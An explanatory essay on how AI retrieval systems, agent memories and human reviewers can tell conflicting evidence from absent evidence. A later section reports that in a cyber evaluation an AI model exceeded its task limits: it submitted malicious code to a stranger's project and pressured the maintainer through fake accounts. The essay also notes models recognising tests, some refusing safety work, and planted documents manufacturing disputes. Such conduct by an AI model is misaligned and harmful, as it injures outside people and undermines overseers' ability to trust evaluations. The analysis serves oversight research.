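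The remaining passages usually go into the prompt as one block of text. If the block doesn't identify its sources, the model can't distinguish a trial and a press release about it from two separate trials. The model then writes a single answer, and accuracy scores do little to penalize it for leaving out a dispute. When Wang and colleagues removed the conflict notes from their own system, correctness fell by only 1.3 percentage points, while the rating for transparency fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5.

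### EvidentialRAG, step by step

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, July 2026) describes a four-step system that applies Dempster-Shafer theory between the search and the answer.

1. A small language model reads each of five passages and extracts the answer it gives, if any. It merges different wordings of the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City". The M distinct answers form the frame.
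2. The same model scores the evidence that each passage provides for each answer. The software turns these scores into masses as subjective logic does, with M as the starting weight and vacuity as the ignorance mass.
3. The software merges the passages one at a time. If h is the product of the two ignorance masses and K is the conflict mass, the new ignorance mass is h + λK. The answers share the rest in proportion to their non-conflicting support. With λ at 1 this moves all of K to ignorance, as Yager's rule does, but the default is 0.6.
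4. The final ignorance mass, U, decides what happens next. Below 0.35 the system answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65 it explains that the sources disagree. At 0.65 or above it declines to answer and describes what further evidence it would need.

Suppose the frame is {safe, unsafe} and the trial gets 8 units of evidence for "safe". M is 2, so the trial has a mass of 8 ÷ (8 + 2), or 0.8, on "safe" and 0.2 on the whole frame, as in the earlier examples. The case reports get the same masses for "unsafe". K is 0.64 and h is 0.04, so U is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64, or 0.424, and the system correctly tells the pharmacist that the sources disagree. If the sources are instead two leaflets with no evidence on the combination, U is 1 and the system correctly declines to answer.

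U mixes conflict with ignorance, so it also gives wrong results for other sets of passages. The table shows what the published formulas and default settings give for five cases. The weak report has 2 units of evidence for "safe".

| Passages, in order of merging | U | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, case reports | 0.424 | Explains that the sources disagree |
| Leaflet, leaflet | 1 | Declines to answer |
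| Weak report, leaflet | 0.5 | Explains that the sources disagree |
| Trial, case reports, press release about the trial | 0.223 | Answers "safe" |
| Trial, press release about the trial, case reports | 0.469 | Explains that the sources disagree |

In the third row, nothing disagrees with the weak report, but at that level of U the model is instructed to describe a disagreement. The last two rows contain the same three passages, but if the press release comes last, the pharmacist gets a plain "safe" and may never hear about the patients who bled.

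Hossain and colleagues already compute the average K over all pairs of passages, which would help, but they use it only for diagnosis. The average is 0.64 for the trial with the case reports and 0 for the weak report with the leaflet. It shrinks as passages that give no evidence either way are added, and adding three leaflets to the trial and case reports would lower it to 0.064. The largest K for any pair would stay at 0.64, so a system that used this maximum alongside the ignorance mass could choose the right explanation in all five cases.

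The formulas also don't cover the clearest case of absent evidence, a search that produces no candidate answers. M and the total evidence are then both 0, so the ignorance mass is 0 divided by 0. A developer would have to handle this case separately.

### What EvidentialRAG's results support

The main test used CRAG benchmark questions for which the retrieved evidence was unreliable or contradictory. A response counted as a hallucination if it made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. It handled a conflict properly if it acknowledged the disagreement, summarized the competing claims and didn't commit to one.

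| System | Hallucinations | Conflicts handled properly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 68.4% | 12.1% |
| Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of retrieval | 45.3% | 35.2% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% |
| EvidentialRAG with λ = 1 | 35.2% | 49.8% |
| EvidentialRAG with Dempster's rule | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| EvidentialRAG without the choice of response by U | 54.1% | 29.8% |

On ordinary questions, the system did about as well as Corrective RAG (53.8% exact answers on CRAG, compared with 54.1%), so the extra caution barely reduced accuracy.

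Removing the choice of response hurt performance more than changing the merging rule. The thresholds may account for part of the difference between merging rules. Dempster's rule gives the trial and the case reports an ignorance mass of only 0.111, which is below the 0.35 threshold, so a system that keeps that threshold would answer directly. A lower threshold might recover some of the loss.

Hallucinations fell from 38.2% with thresholds of 0.20 and 0.50 to 32.1% with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.80, which is harder to explain. Higher thresholds should make the system answer more questions directly, so hallucinations should have risen if U identified the risky questions well.

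The refusal test used by Hossain and colleagues can't show whether the system distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence. They count a response as a refusal if it declines to answer or reports a disagreement, and they count a refusal as correct if the evidence is missing or in conflict. The system would therefore get full credit for telling the pharmacist that two leaflets disagree when neither addresses the question.

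### Asking for what is missing

The system in *INFOGATHERER* asks the user questions before it decides. It builds a network of possible conclusions, intermediate conditions and observable facts from retrieved documents. A language model reads each relevant snippet and places mass on one state, on a pair of states, or on the whole frame if the snippet is vague. The software then estimates how much each possible question would reduce two quantities:

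- *Nonspecificity* = the sum of m(A) × log(2^|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of answers in the set A. It is 0 when all the mass is on single answers.
- *Discord* = −Σ m(A) log m(A), which rises as the mass spreads over competing sets.

The system reduces nonspecificity first, then discord once nonspecificity is below a preset level. This order makes sense for a patient who has mentioned only a sore throat, but it works less well when documents contradict each other, because the system merges them by Yager's rule. With logarithms to base 2, the trial and the case reports have a nonspecificity of 1.08 and a discord of 1.22, while two silent sources have 1.58 and 0. The two cases differ in discord, but unless the preset level is above 1.08, the system starts by treating both as a lack of information. Its question may still help if it happens to be about the dose or age that explains the conflict.

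The researchers compared the system with a version that used ordinary probabilities and assumed equal chances where the documents gave no probabilities. Belief functions raised the rate of correct conclusions by 1.8 to 6.4 percentage points across two models and two subjects, law and medicine, and the system asked slightly fewer questions. One model simulated the users and answered from a list of facts about each case. The scores covered only the final conclusion and the number of questions, so they don't show whether the system recognized contradictory documents. The documents themselves may matter less than the design suggests, because in medicine, replacing the textbooks with reference text that the model wrote itself raised the success rate from 69.3% to 74.6%.

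### Judging each document, and learning when to abstain

Two other designs teach a model to examine its evidence without belief functions. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to write a structured record before each answer. The model labels each document "supports", "partially supports" or "irrelevant" and notes its key fact. It then chooses one of the five types of disagreement from the CONFLICTS benchmark and writes either an answer with citations or a fixed refusal for insufficient evidence.

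The labels describe whether a document helps answer the question, so there is no label for "refutes". The trial and the case reports would both be labelled as support, and the conflict would appear only when the model compared their key facts. The leaflets would all be labelled irrelevant. A user who can read the record can therefore tell contradictory evidence from absent evidence, provided the model fills it in correctly.

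On a benchmark of 736 questions, 128 of them without enough evidence to answer, the original models had F1 scores for refusing between 0.255 and 0.429 under a detailed prompt. The training raised these scores to between 0.826 and 0.926. But the models may partly have learned to recognize the style of one earlier dataset, because all 128 questions came from material based on it, the answerable questions came from elsewhere, and the training data also included refusals from it.

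The evidence on conflict is weaker. Under the same prompt, a score measuring whether models respond as each type of disagreement requires changed by between −0.03 and +0.13. The score also covers questions without any conflict, and the automated judges agreed with people only moderately (a kappa of 0.41). Telling the trained models the correct type of disagreement raised the score by 0.013 on average, far less than the 24 points that untrained models gained in the original CONFLICTS study. The trained models may already have identified most types correctly, or the judges may have been too inconsistent to detect an improvement.

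Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, trained a model on three versions of each question:

| Documents supplied | Response the model learns |
|---|---|
| Documents that support the correct answer | The correct answer |
| The same documents plus distractors | The correct answer |
| The distractors alone | "Insufficient information." |

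A model trained only on the first two versions answered every question in the third, because its training had not covered that case. Adding the third version to the training data reduced the rate of these unsupported answers from 100% to 0% on questions where the search had missed the evidence. Accuracy on supported questions stayed at 66.13%.

The distractors had to match the question. When the researchers used documents from other questions to teach abstention, the model still gave unsupported answers 66.6% of the time. That matters for the pharmacist, whose leaflets are about the right drugs. The trained model also struggled with documents that were nearly sufficient. When it had only one of the necessary documents, it answered 83% of the time. In a test involving negation, where the evidence was also insufficient, it answered 99% of the questions.

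This design separates absent evidence from everything else and has the model answer even when the evidence conflicts. The second version assumes that one side is correct and teaches the model to give that side's answer. In an unresolved dispute, such as the one over drugs A and B, the pharmacist would get one side's answer with no mention of the other.

### What agent memories record

AI agents that work over many sessions store what they learn in an external memory. A pharmacy's agent might note on Monday that drug A is safe with drug B, then rely on that note on Friday with no record of where it came from. Stored facts can also go out of date, which is a different problem from absent or contradictory evidence.

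Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *WorldLines*, tested memories for simulated household robots and built one of their own, called ObsMem. It keeps a history of each fact, such as where a laptop is, and gives the current version one of four marks:

- *Contradicted*: there is evidence against it.
- *Uncertain*: several later events may have changed it.
- *Stale*: at least one later event may have changed it, or the robot only heard about it from someone.
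- *Fresh*: none of these applies.

The software checks the marks in this order and stops at the first that fits, so a fact that is both old and contradicted is marked only as contradicted. "Stale" has two possible meanings. Absent evidence has no mark because the marks apply only to facts already in the memory.

ObsMem scored 0.713 on 310 questions about past events, compared with 0.575 for the best rival, but the marks explain only part of that lead. On a subset of 62 questions, hiding the marks reduced the score from 0.699 to 0.651. The largest drop, from 0.278 to 0, was on questions about things the robot had not yet seen, but there were only six of these.

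*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a fuller set of labels for what an agent may say about itself and its user. Each query gets one status and can also get any combination of three flags.

| Label | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Status | Accepted evidence meets the standard |
| Unknown | Status | No qualifying evidence is available |
| Unavailable | Status | Necessary evidence is lost, erased or inaccessible |
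| Conflicted | Flag | Current claims disagree |
| Stale | Flag | The evidence no longer applies at this date |
| Withheld | Flag | Relevant evidence exists, but this user may not see it |

If two conflicting claims both meet the standard, the result is "Supported" with the flag "Conflicted", and the agent can report both versions. An "Unknown" result is never grounds for the agent to say that a claim is false. "Unavailable" covers the burned medical record, which Belnap's N could not distinguish from a question that nobody has studied yet. The design also lets the agent give the same reply as for "Unknown" when saying that a record is withheld might reveal a secret.

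The evidence that the system works is weak. He and Yu tested it on 24 cases that they wrote by hand. It blocked all 19 unsafe statements and allowed all five supported ones, while a simpler rule based on source labels let 18 of the unsafe ones through. The cases were already in structured form, so the test shows that the rules work as intended, but not that a language model can turn ordinary conversation into the right labels.

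*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents doubt by storing rival conclusions side by side, each with its own probability. Two such conclusions are "API X has failed" and "API X is limiting requests" (an API is a service that other software calls). New support of strength Δ raises a conclusion's probability from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99. When an observation supports a rival conclusion, its probability drops to 0.25.

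Keeping the rivals is an improvement on memories that store one conclusion and discard the rest. But the drop to 0.25 loses the reason for the doubt, because a conclusion that had strong support until a contradiction arrived looks the same as one that only ever had weak support. The probabilities also depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. If the trial gives "safe" a probability of 0.8 and equally strong case reports arrive later, "safe" falls to 0.25 and "unsafe" stands at 0.8. If the case reports had come first, the two probabilities would be swapped. The memory archives old probabilities, so software could show that "safe" once stood at 0.8, but the current probability alone doesn't show this.

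### Weak points the designs share

Several of these systems can count copies of one source as independent support. EvidentialRAG by design adds evidence when two passages state the same answer, which is how the press release removed the warning about bleeding. In Belief Memory, five copies of a report with a strength of 0.3 would bring a conclusion to 0.83. He and Yu offer the clearest remedy, which is to trace each item back to its original sources and treat two items as independent only if both have accepted sources and share none. The trial and its press release would then count as one piece of evidence. This works only if the system has a record of the copying, so a web page that repeats the press release without credit would look like a new source. He and Yu's test software also doesn't trace full chains of sources.

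Every design also depends on a model that judges what a passage supports. EvidentialRAG's small model extracted claims correctly from 91.4% of 100 test passages. If its errors are independent, it will misread at least one passage in about 36% of searches that return five. Comparing passages in pairs allows more errors, because five passages make ten pairs. The ConflictRAG detector judged 90.8% of pairs correctly, so under the same assumption about 62% of these searches would include at least one misjudged pair. A misreading can hide a real conflict or produce a false one, and later calculations will not correct it.

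Artificial conflicts can make these detectors look better than they are. Wang and colleagues' detector reached an F1 of 88.7% on a test set where GPT-4o had inserted the contradictions, but 83.4% on naturally ambiguous questions. Accuracy stayed between 89.5% and 91.3% when the threshold for sending a pair of passages to a larger model was set anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, but that check also used the artificial set. Hossain and colleagues chose λ and both thresholds on separate development data, but with the same kind of conflict labels as in the final test. A hospital with different documents would need to choose these values again.

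Extra checks take time and money. EvidentialRAG took 2.1 seconds per question, compared with 1.2 for ordinary RAG. The models that Mishra and colleagues trained to write a full record produced about ten times as much text as models trained to write only answers. In ConflictRAG, asking a large model about every pair of passages cost $0.068 per question and was 95.1% accurate. Letting a small classifier handle the easy pairs cut the cost to $0.026 but lowered accuracy to 90.8%. The number of pairs rises from 10 for five passages to 190 for twenty. EvidentialRAG's method scales better because it judges each passage once and then compares the extracted claims.

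### Which designs faced both defects

| Study | Test of conflicting evidence | Test of absent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but the refusal score pools it with conflict |
| *INFOGATHERER* | No separate score | Missing facts about the user, scored by the final conclusion |
| Mishra and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with a separate score |
| Li and colleagues | Used in training, with no separate score in the main results | Yes |
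| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | No separate score | No separate score |
| He and Yu | Hand-written cases only | Hand-written cases only |
| Liao and colleagues | No separate score in the main tests | No separate score in the main tests |

Mishra and colleagues come closest to a fair test, since their models had to handle several kinds of disagreement and also refuse to answer when the documents were insufficient. The test's main flaw is that the questions with conflicting documents and those with insufficient documents came from different sources. Li and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the question the same and changing the documents, but none of their three versions contains an unresolved conflict.

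## Why does the difference matter for human oversight?

Recording what each document supports is worthwhile only if the record changes what somebody does next. If evidence is absent, they need to search for it, whereas if sources contradict each other, they need to judge between them. Xu similarly argues that retrieving more documents can in principle repair a fact-checker's verdict that had no evidence behind it, but not one that ignored half of the evidence, because that evidence was already there. Another search might still explain a conflict, but the pharmacist only knows what to look for once she has seen that her sources disagree.

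Finding missing evidence and weighing contradictory evidence also suit different people. A librarian can search a database or write to the manufacturer, but weighing a trial against case reports takes clinical training. A manager can't divide cases between librarians and clinicians if the AI labels them all "uncertain".

### A hundred uncertain cases

This example uses invented figures to estimate how much time a label saves. A hospital's software refers 100 cases that it could not settle to a reviewer. In 50 cases the documents contain no evidence on the question, and in the other 50 they conflict. Searching for missing evidence takes 30 minutes per case and comparing conflicting sources takes 20, so the necessary work takes 50 × 30 + 50 × 20 = 2,500 minutes. A reviewer who starts with the wrong task finishes it before doing the right one.

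| How the reviewer chooses where to start | Extra work | Total | Label stops helping at an error rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches first in every case | 1,500 minutes | 4,000 minutes | 60% |
| Compares sources first in every case | 1,000 minutes | 3,500 minutes | 40% |
| Skims each file for 4 minutes to see which job it needs | 400 minutes | 2,900 minutes | 16% |
| Follows a label that is always right | 0 | 2,500 minutes | n/a |

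If the label is wrong for a share e of each kind of case, the errors lead to 50e needless searches and 50e needless comparisons, which take 2,500e minutes in total. The last column gives the value of e at which this wasted time equals the extra work without a label. For the reviewer who skims, that extra work is 400 minutes, so e is 0.16.

The 16% limit is the most realistic of the three, because most reviewers would look at the file before starting a half-hour search. It depends heavily on file length. If skimming takes 10 minutes, the label can be wrong 40% of the time before it stops helping, but the limit drops to 2% if the conflict is obvious within 30 seconds.

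Some existing systems would pass the 16% test. When Xu's three older models voted on 150 claims with conflicting evidence, they labelled 116 "conflicting" and about six "not enough". Of 35 claims without enough evidence, they labelled 24 correctly and about five "conflicting". They gave a verdict for or against the remaining claims, so those would never have reached a reviewer. Of the claims that would have reached one, they mislabelled about 5% of those with conflicting evidence and 17% of those without enough. At those rates, the labels would cause about 246 minutes of extra work in the hospital's queue, two and a half hours less than skimming would.

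That estimate is fragile because the 17% comes from 29 claims. A real queue would also include cases with a definite answer that the software had missed, and automated judges can produce many of these. In the study of roles and model size by Pavlíček and colleagues, only a quarter of one larger model's "not enough" verdicts were right. A reviewer would do better to ignore a label that unreliable and skim.

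The example also leaves out that wrongly showing a gap is a more serious error than wrongly showing a conflict. If the label wrongly shows a conflict, the reviewer opens the leaflets and soon sees that there is nothing to compare. If it wrongly shows a gap, she searches for more evidence and may never open the file with the case reports. If her search turns up a second favourable trial, she might approve the combination without learning that anyone had bled. A developer who can reduce one error only by increasing the other should accept more false conflicts to get fewer false gaps.

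### Climate science and medicine

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has asked its authors since 2010 to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. "Robust evidence, low agreement" means that many good studies disagree, while "limited evidence, high agreement" means that there are few studies but they all agree.

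The authors can then turn the pair into a single level of confidence, from very low to very high. The guidance leaves them some freedom, and both of those pairs could end up as "medium confidence". A reader who sees only the final phrase is no better off than the pharmacist with her 0.5. The two scales also overlap because the guidance counts consistency as part of what makes evidence robust, so a sharp conflict may lower both ratings.

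Many medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons. One is inconsistency, meaning that the studies' results differ and nobody can explain why. Another is imprecision, which usually means that the studies had too few patients or events to narrow down the size of an effect. The other three are risk of bias, indirectness (the studies covered different patients or treatments from those in question) and publication bias.

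Suppose five large trials find that drugs A and B cause bleeding and five find that they don't. In another case, one trial of 40 patients finds no bleeding but is too small to rule it out. Reviewers might rate both bodies of evidence "low", but the tables that accompany a GRADE rating would list inconsistency as the reason for the first and imprecision for the second. Researchers would respond to inconsistency by looking for differences between the trials, such as dose, and to imprecision by recruiting more patients.

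Imprecision is a shortage of evidence, not a complete lack, so it only approximates state N. A GRADE panel with only the leaflets would have no study of the combination to rate. The useful feature for AI developers is the layout, which puts a one-word summary first and the reason next to it.

### How people react to conflict and to ignorance

People treat the two kinds of doubt differently, even when the uncertainty is equal. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) compared responses to two pairs of sources that conveyed the same information. In one pair, two equally believable sources disagreed; in the other, both gave the same vague message. People generally preferred the vague pair, and they judged the conflicting pair less credible. Smithson suggests that disagreement makes people suspect the sources and forces them to disagree with at least one.

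The preference was clear when the outcome was good, but when the outcome was bad, people split almost evenly. If a bad outcome was very likely, they even preferred the conflicting sources, perhaps because one of them offered some hope. The lower credibility of conflicting sources did not depend on the outcome in this way.

A later experiment comes closer to separating contradictory evidence from absent evidence. In *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019) asked 470 adults to imagine running a gallery that had received two collections of 20 artworks. Two experts had checked each collection for forgeries. In the summary version, the experts on one collection were unsure and reported that between 8 and 12 works were genuine, while the experts on the other disagreed, one counting 8 and the other 12. In the itemised version,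 participants saw each expert's verdict on every work. The unsure experts both marked the doubtful works "undetermined", while one of the conflicting experts marked them "genuine" and the other "not genuine".

| Choice of experts to hire again | Summary | Itemised |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on every work, over unsure | 84% | 85% |
| Agreed on every work, over conflicting | 82% | 82% |
| Unsure, over conflicting | 65% | 57% |

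Most people chose the unsure experts over the conflicting ones, though the majority shrank when they could see each verdict. But when a pair in full agreement was available (first two rows), participants rejected unsure experts about as often as conflicting ones, so conflict aversion appeared only in the direct comparison. The choices were also hypothetical, with no reward for a good decision. Other experiments have found that conflicting information about a medical treatment makes people less willing to take it and less trusting of its sources.

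If users trust "we found little information" more than "our sources disagree", software companies have an incentive to misreport conflicts as gaps to make their products look more reliable. Showing users the documents may help, since the preference was weaker when people saw the individual verdicts.

An unexplained "unsure" can also mislead people. In a 2024 experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, with over 2,000 participants, fact-checks written by ChatGPT did not improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When the fact-check of a false headline was "unsure", people believed the headline more. They may have taken "unsure" as a sign that the story might be true. The experiment did not test whether giving a reason, such as "no source mentions this", would have prevented the effect. Pavlíček and colleagues cite related evidence that readers who saw a convincing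 but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw none, and that retrieved passages were a safer aid.

### Evidence about AI systems themselves

Overseers face the same problem when they assess a claim that an AI model has no severe hidden misalignment, meaning a lasting tendency to act against its developers' intentions. As with the register of drug interactions, finding nothing supports the claim only to the extent that the tests would have detected such misalignment. If an assessor starts with a 10% probability that the model is misaligned, a clean result lowers it to about 0.6% if the tests catch 95% of cases, but only to about 7% if they catch 30%. These figures are illustrative and assume that the tests never raise false alarms.

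Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reflects some of this in its structure. It argues separately that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists as a limitation that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect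 a higher risk. Their own review was limited too. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

Refusals can leave a different kind of gap in the evidence. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no cases. Two of the models, both now old, often refused safety-related work. A refused task provides no evidence about how the model would have done it, so the lack of confirmed sabotage is weaker evidence about those two models.

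In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The other 34 runs don't contradict these nine, because all 43 fit the conclusion that the model sometimes behaves this way.

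In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case in a simulation and found that the model continued its attack despite contradictory evidence. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" still failed to stop it in three of 25 samples.

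The model's answers therefore support the claim that it respects the limits of a task, but its actions contradict that claim. Collecting more of both would not settle the matter. Somebody has to judge which better predicts how the model behaves at work, and its actions at work surely do. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated.

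They also gave eight models 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But the possibility that the challenge was an alignment test came up far more often in the newer models' reasoning than in Mythos 5's, where it appeared in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment.

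When a model recognises a test, a good result becomes weaker evidence that the model is well aligned. Recognising the test is not evidence that the model is badly aligned, so this second finding is not another set of mixed signs.

| Claim | Evidence | Closest state | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 respects the limits of its task | Its answers support this and its actions contradict it | B | Judge which better predicts its behaviour in use |
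| Opus 5.5 respects the limits of its task | No attacks, in tests it may have recognised | T, with weak support | Design tests that are harder to recognise |
| A model has no severe hidden misalignment | No sign, from tests that might miss it | Between T and N | Measure how much the tests miss |

Neither METR nor AISI uses the four evidence states, but the states fit their findings well and help explain why "the evidence is mixed" would be a poor summary of any of the three rows. An overseer who read that summary might order more of the same tests, which would not help in any of the three cases.

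### Objections

One planted document can turn a settled claim into a conflict. In Belnap's system, a single denial moves a claim from T to B however many sources support it. Someone who can't make the software call a safe drug unsafe may settle for having it call the drug's safety "disputed", and the reviewer must spend another 20 minutes on each planted dispute. The tactic is older than AI. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in 1969, when the evidence that smoking causes disease was already strong.

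A better defence than removing the conflict label is to weigh each side before raising the alarm. Without the label, the software would be no safer, because a planted document can also change the answer without any warning, as it did for the research agent in *DRNOISE*. The trial puts a mass of 0.8 on "safe", so a denial with the same mass gives a conflict mass K of 0.64. If the denial comes from an unknown website that the hospital rates at 0.1 for reliability, discounting lowers its mass to 0.08 and K to 0.064. A hospital that refers only cases with a K above 0.3, say, would not refer this one. But real warnings can also start in obscure places, such as a few case reports from a small clinic, so the software should keep weak denials in the file, where a later report can add to them.

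Labels for doubt can also become a way to avoid answering. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 of 300 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on only 156. The larger models in the study declined to decide far more often and were no more accurate on the claims they did decide. Anyone relying on such labels should require proof. For a conflict, the software can quote a passage from each side, which a reviewer can check in a minute. For a gap, it can only list the sources it searched and the queries it used. That is harder to check, so a manager might include some cases with known evidence and count how many the software reports as gaps.

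Reviewers already have too many messages to read, and another layer of warnings could easily make this worse. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of their computers' drug safety alerts. The two labels should therefore replace a general "uncertain" message, and should appear only where they change the next step. If the files are so short that a reviewer sees the conflict at once, the hospital should leave the labels out.

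The last objection is that a calibrated probability may be all anyone needs when there is no time to look for more evidence. (Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, half of the claims rated 0.5 turn out to be true.) If a patient needs a decision now, the best choice at 0.5 under standard decision theory is the same whether the documents conflict or don't address the question. This objection is largely correct, though the reason for the doubt would still matter afterwards to whoever has to explain the decision or review it when a new study appears.

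However, a probability can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for each kind of case. Suppose the software rates 100 drug pairs at 0.5, and 50 of them turn out to be safe. Its documents contain nothing about half of the pairs and contradict each other about the rest. Since most unstudied pairs are harmless, 35 of the 50 unstudied pairs might be safe, but only 15 of the 50 disputed ones. Suppose the patients need both drugs so badly that a combination is worth giving whenever its chance of being safe is above 0.6. Going by the 0.5 alone, a pharmacist would withhold all 100 combinations. If she also knew which pairs were disputed and had the past record for each group, she would give the 50 unstudied ones, whose chance of being safe is 0.7. Calibrating the probability separately for each group would help her just as much, but the software would first have to tell the two groups apart.
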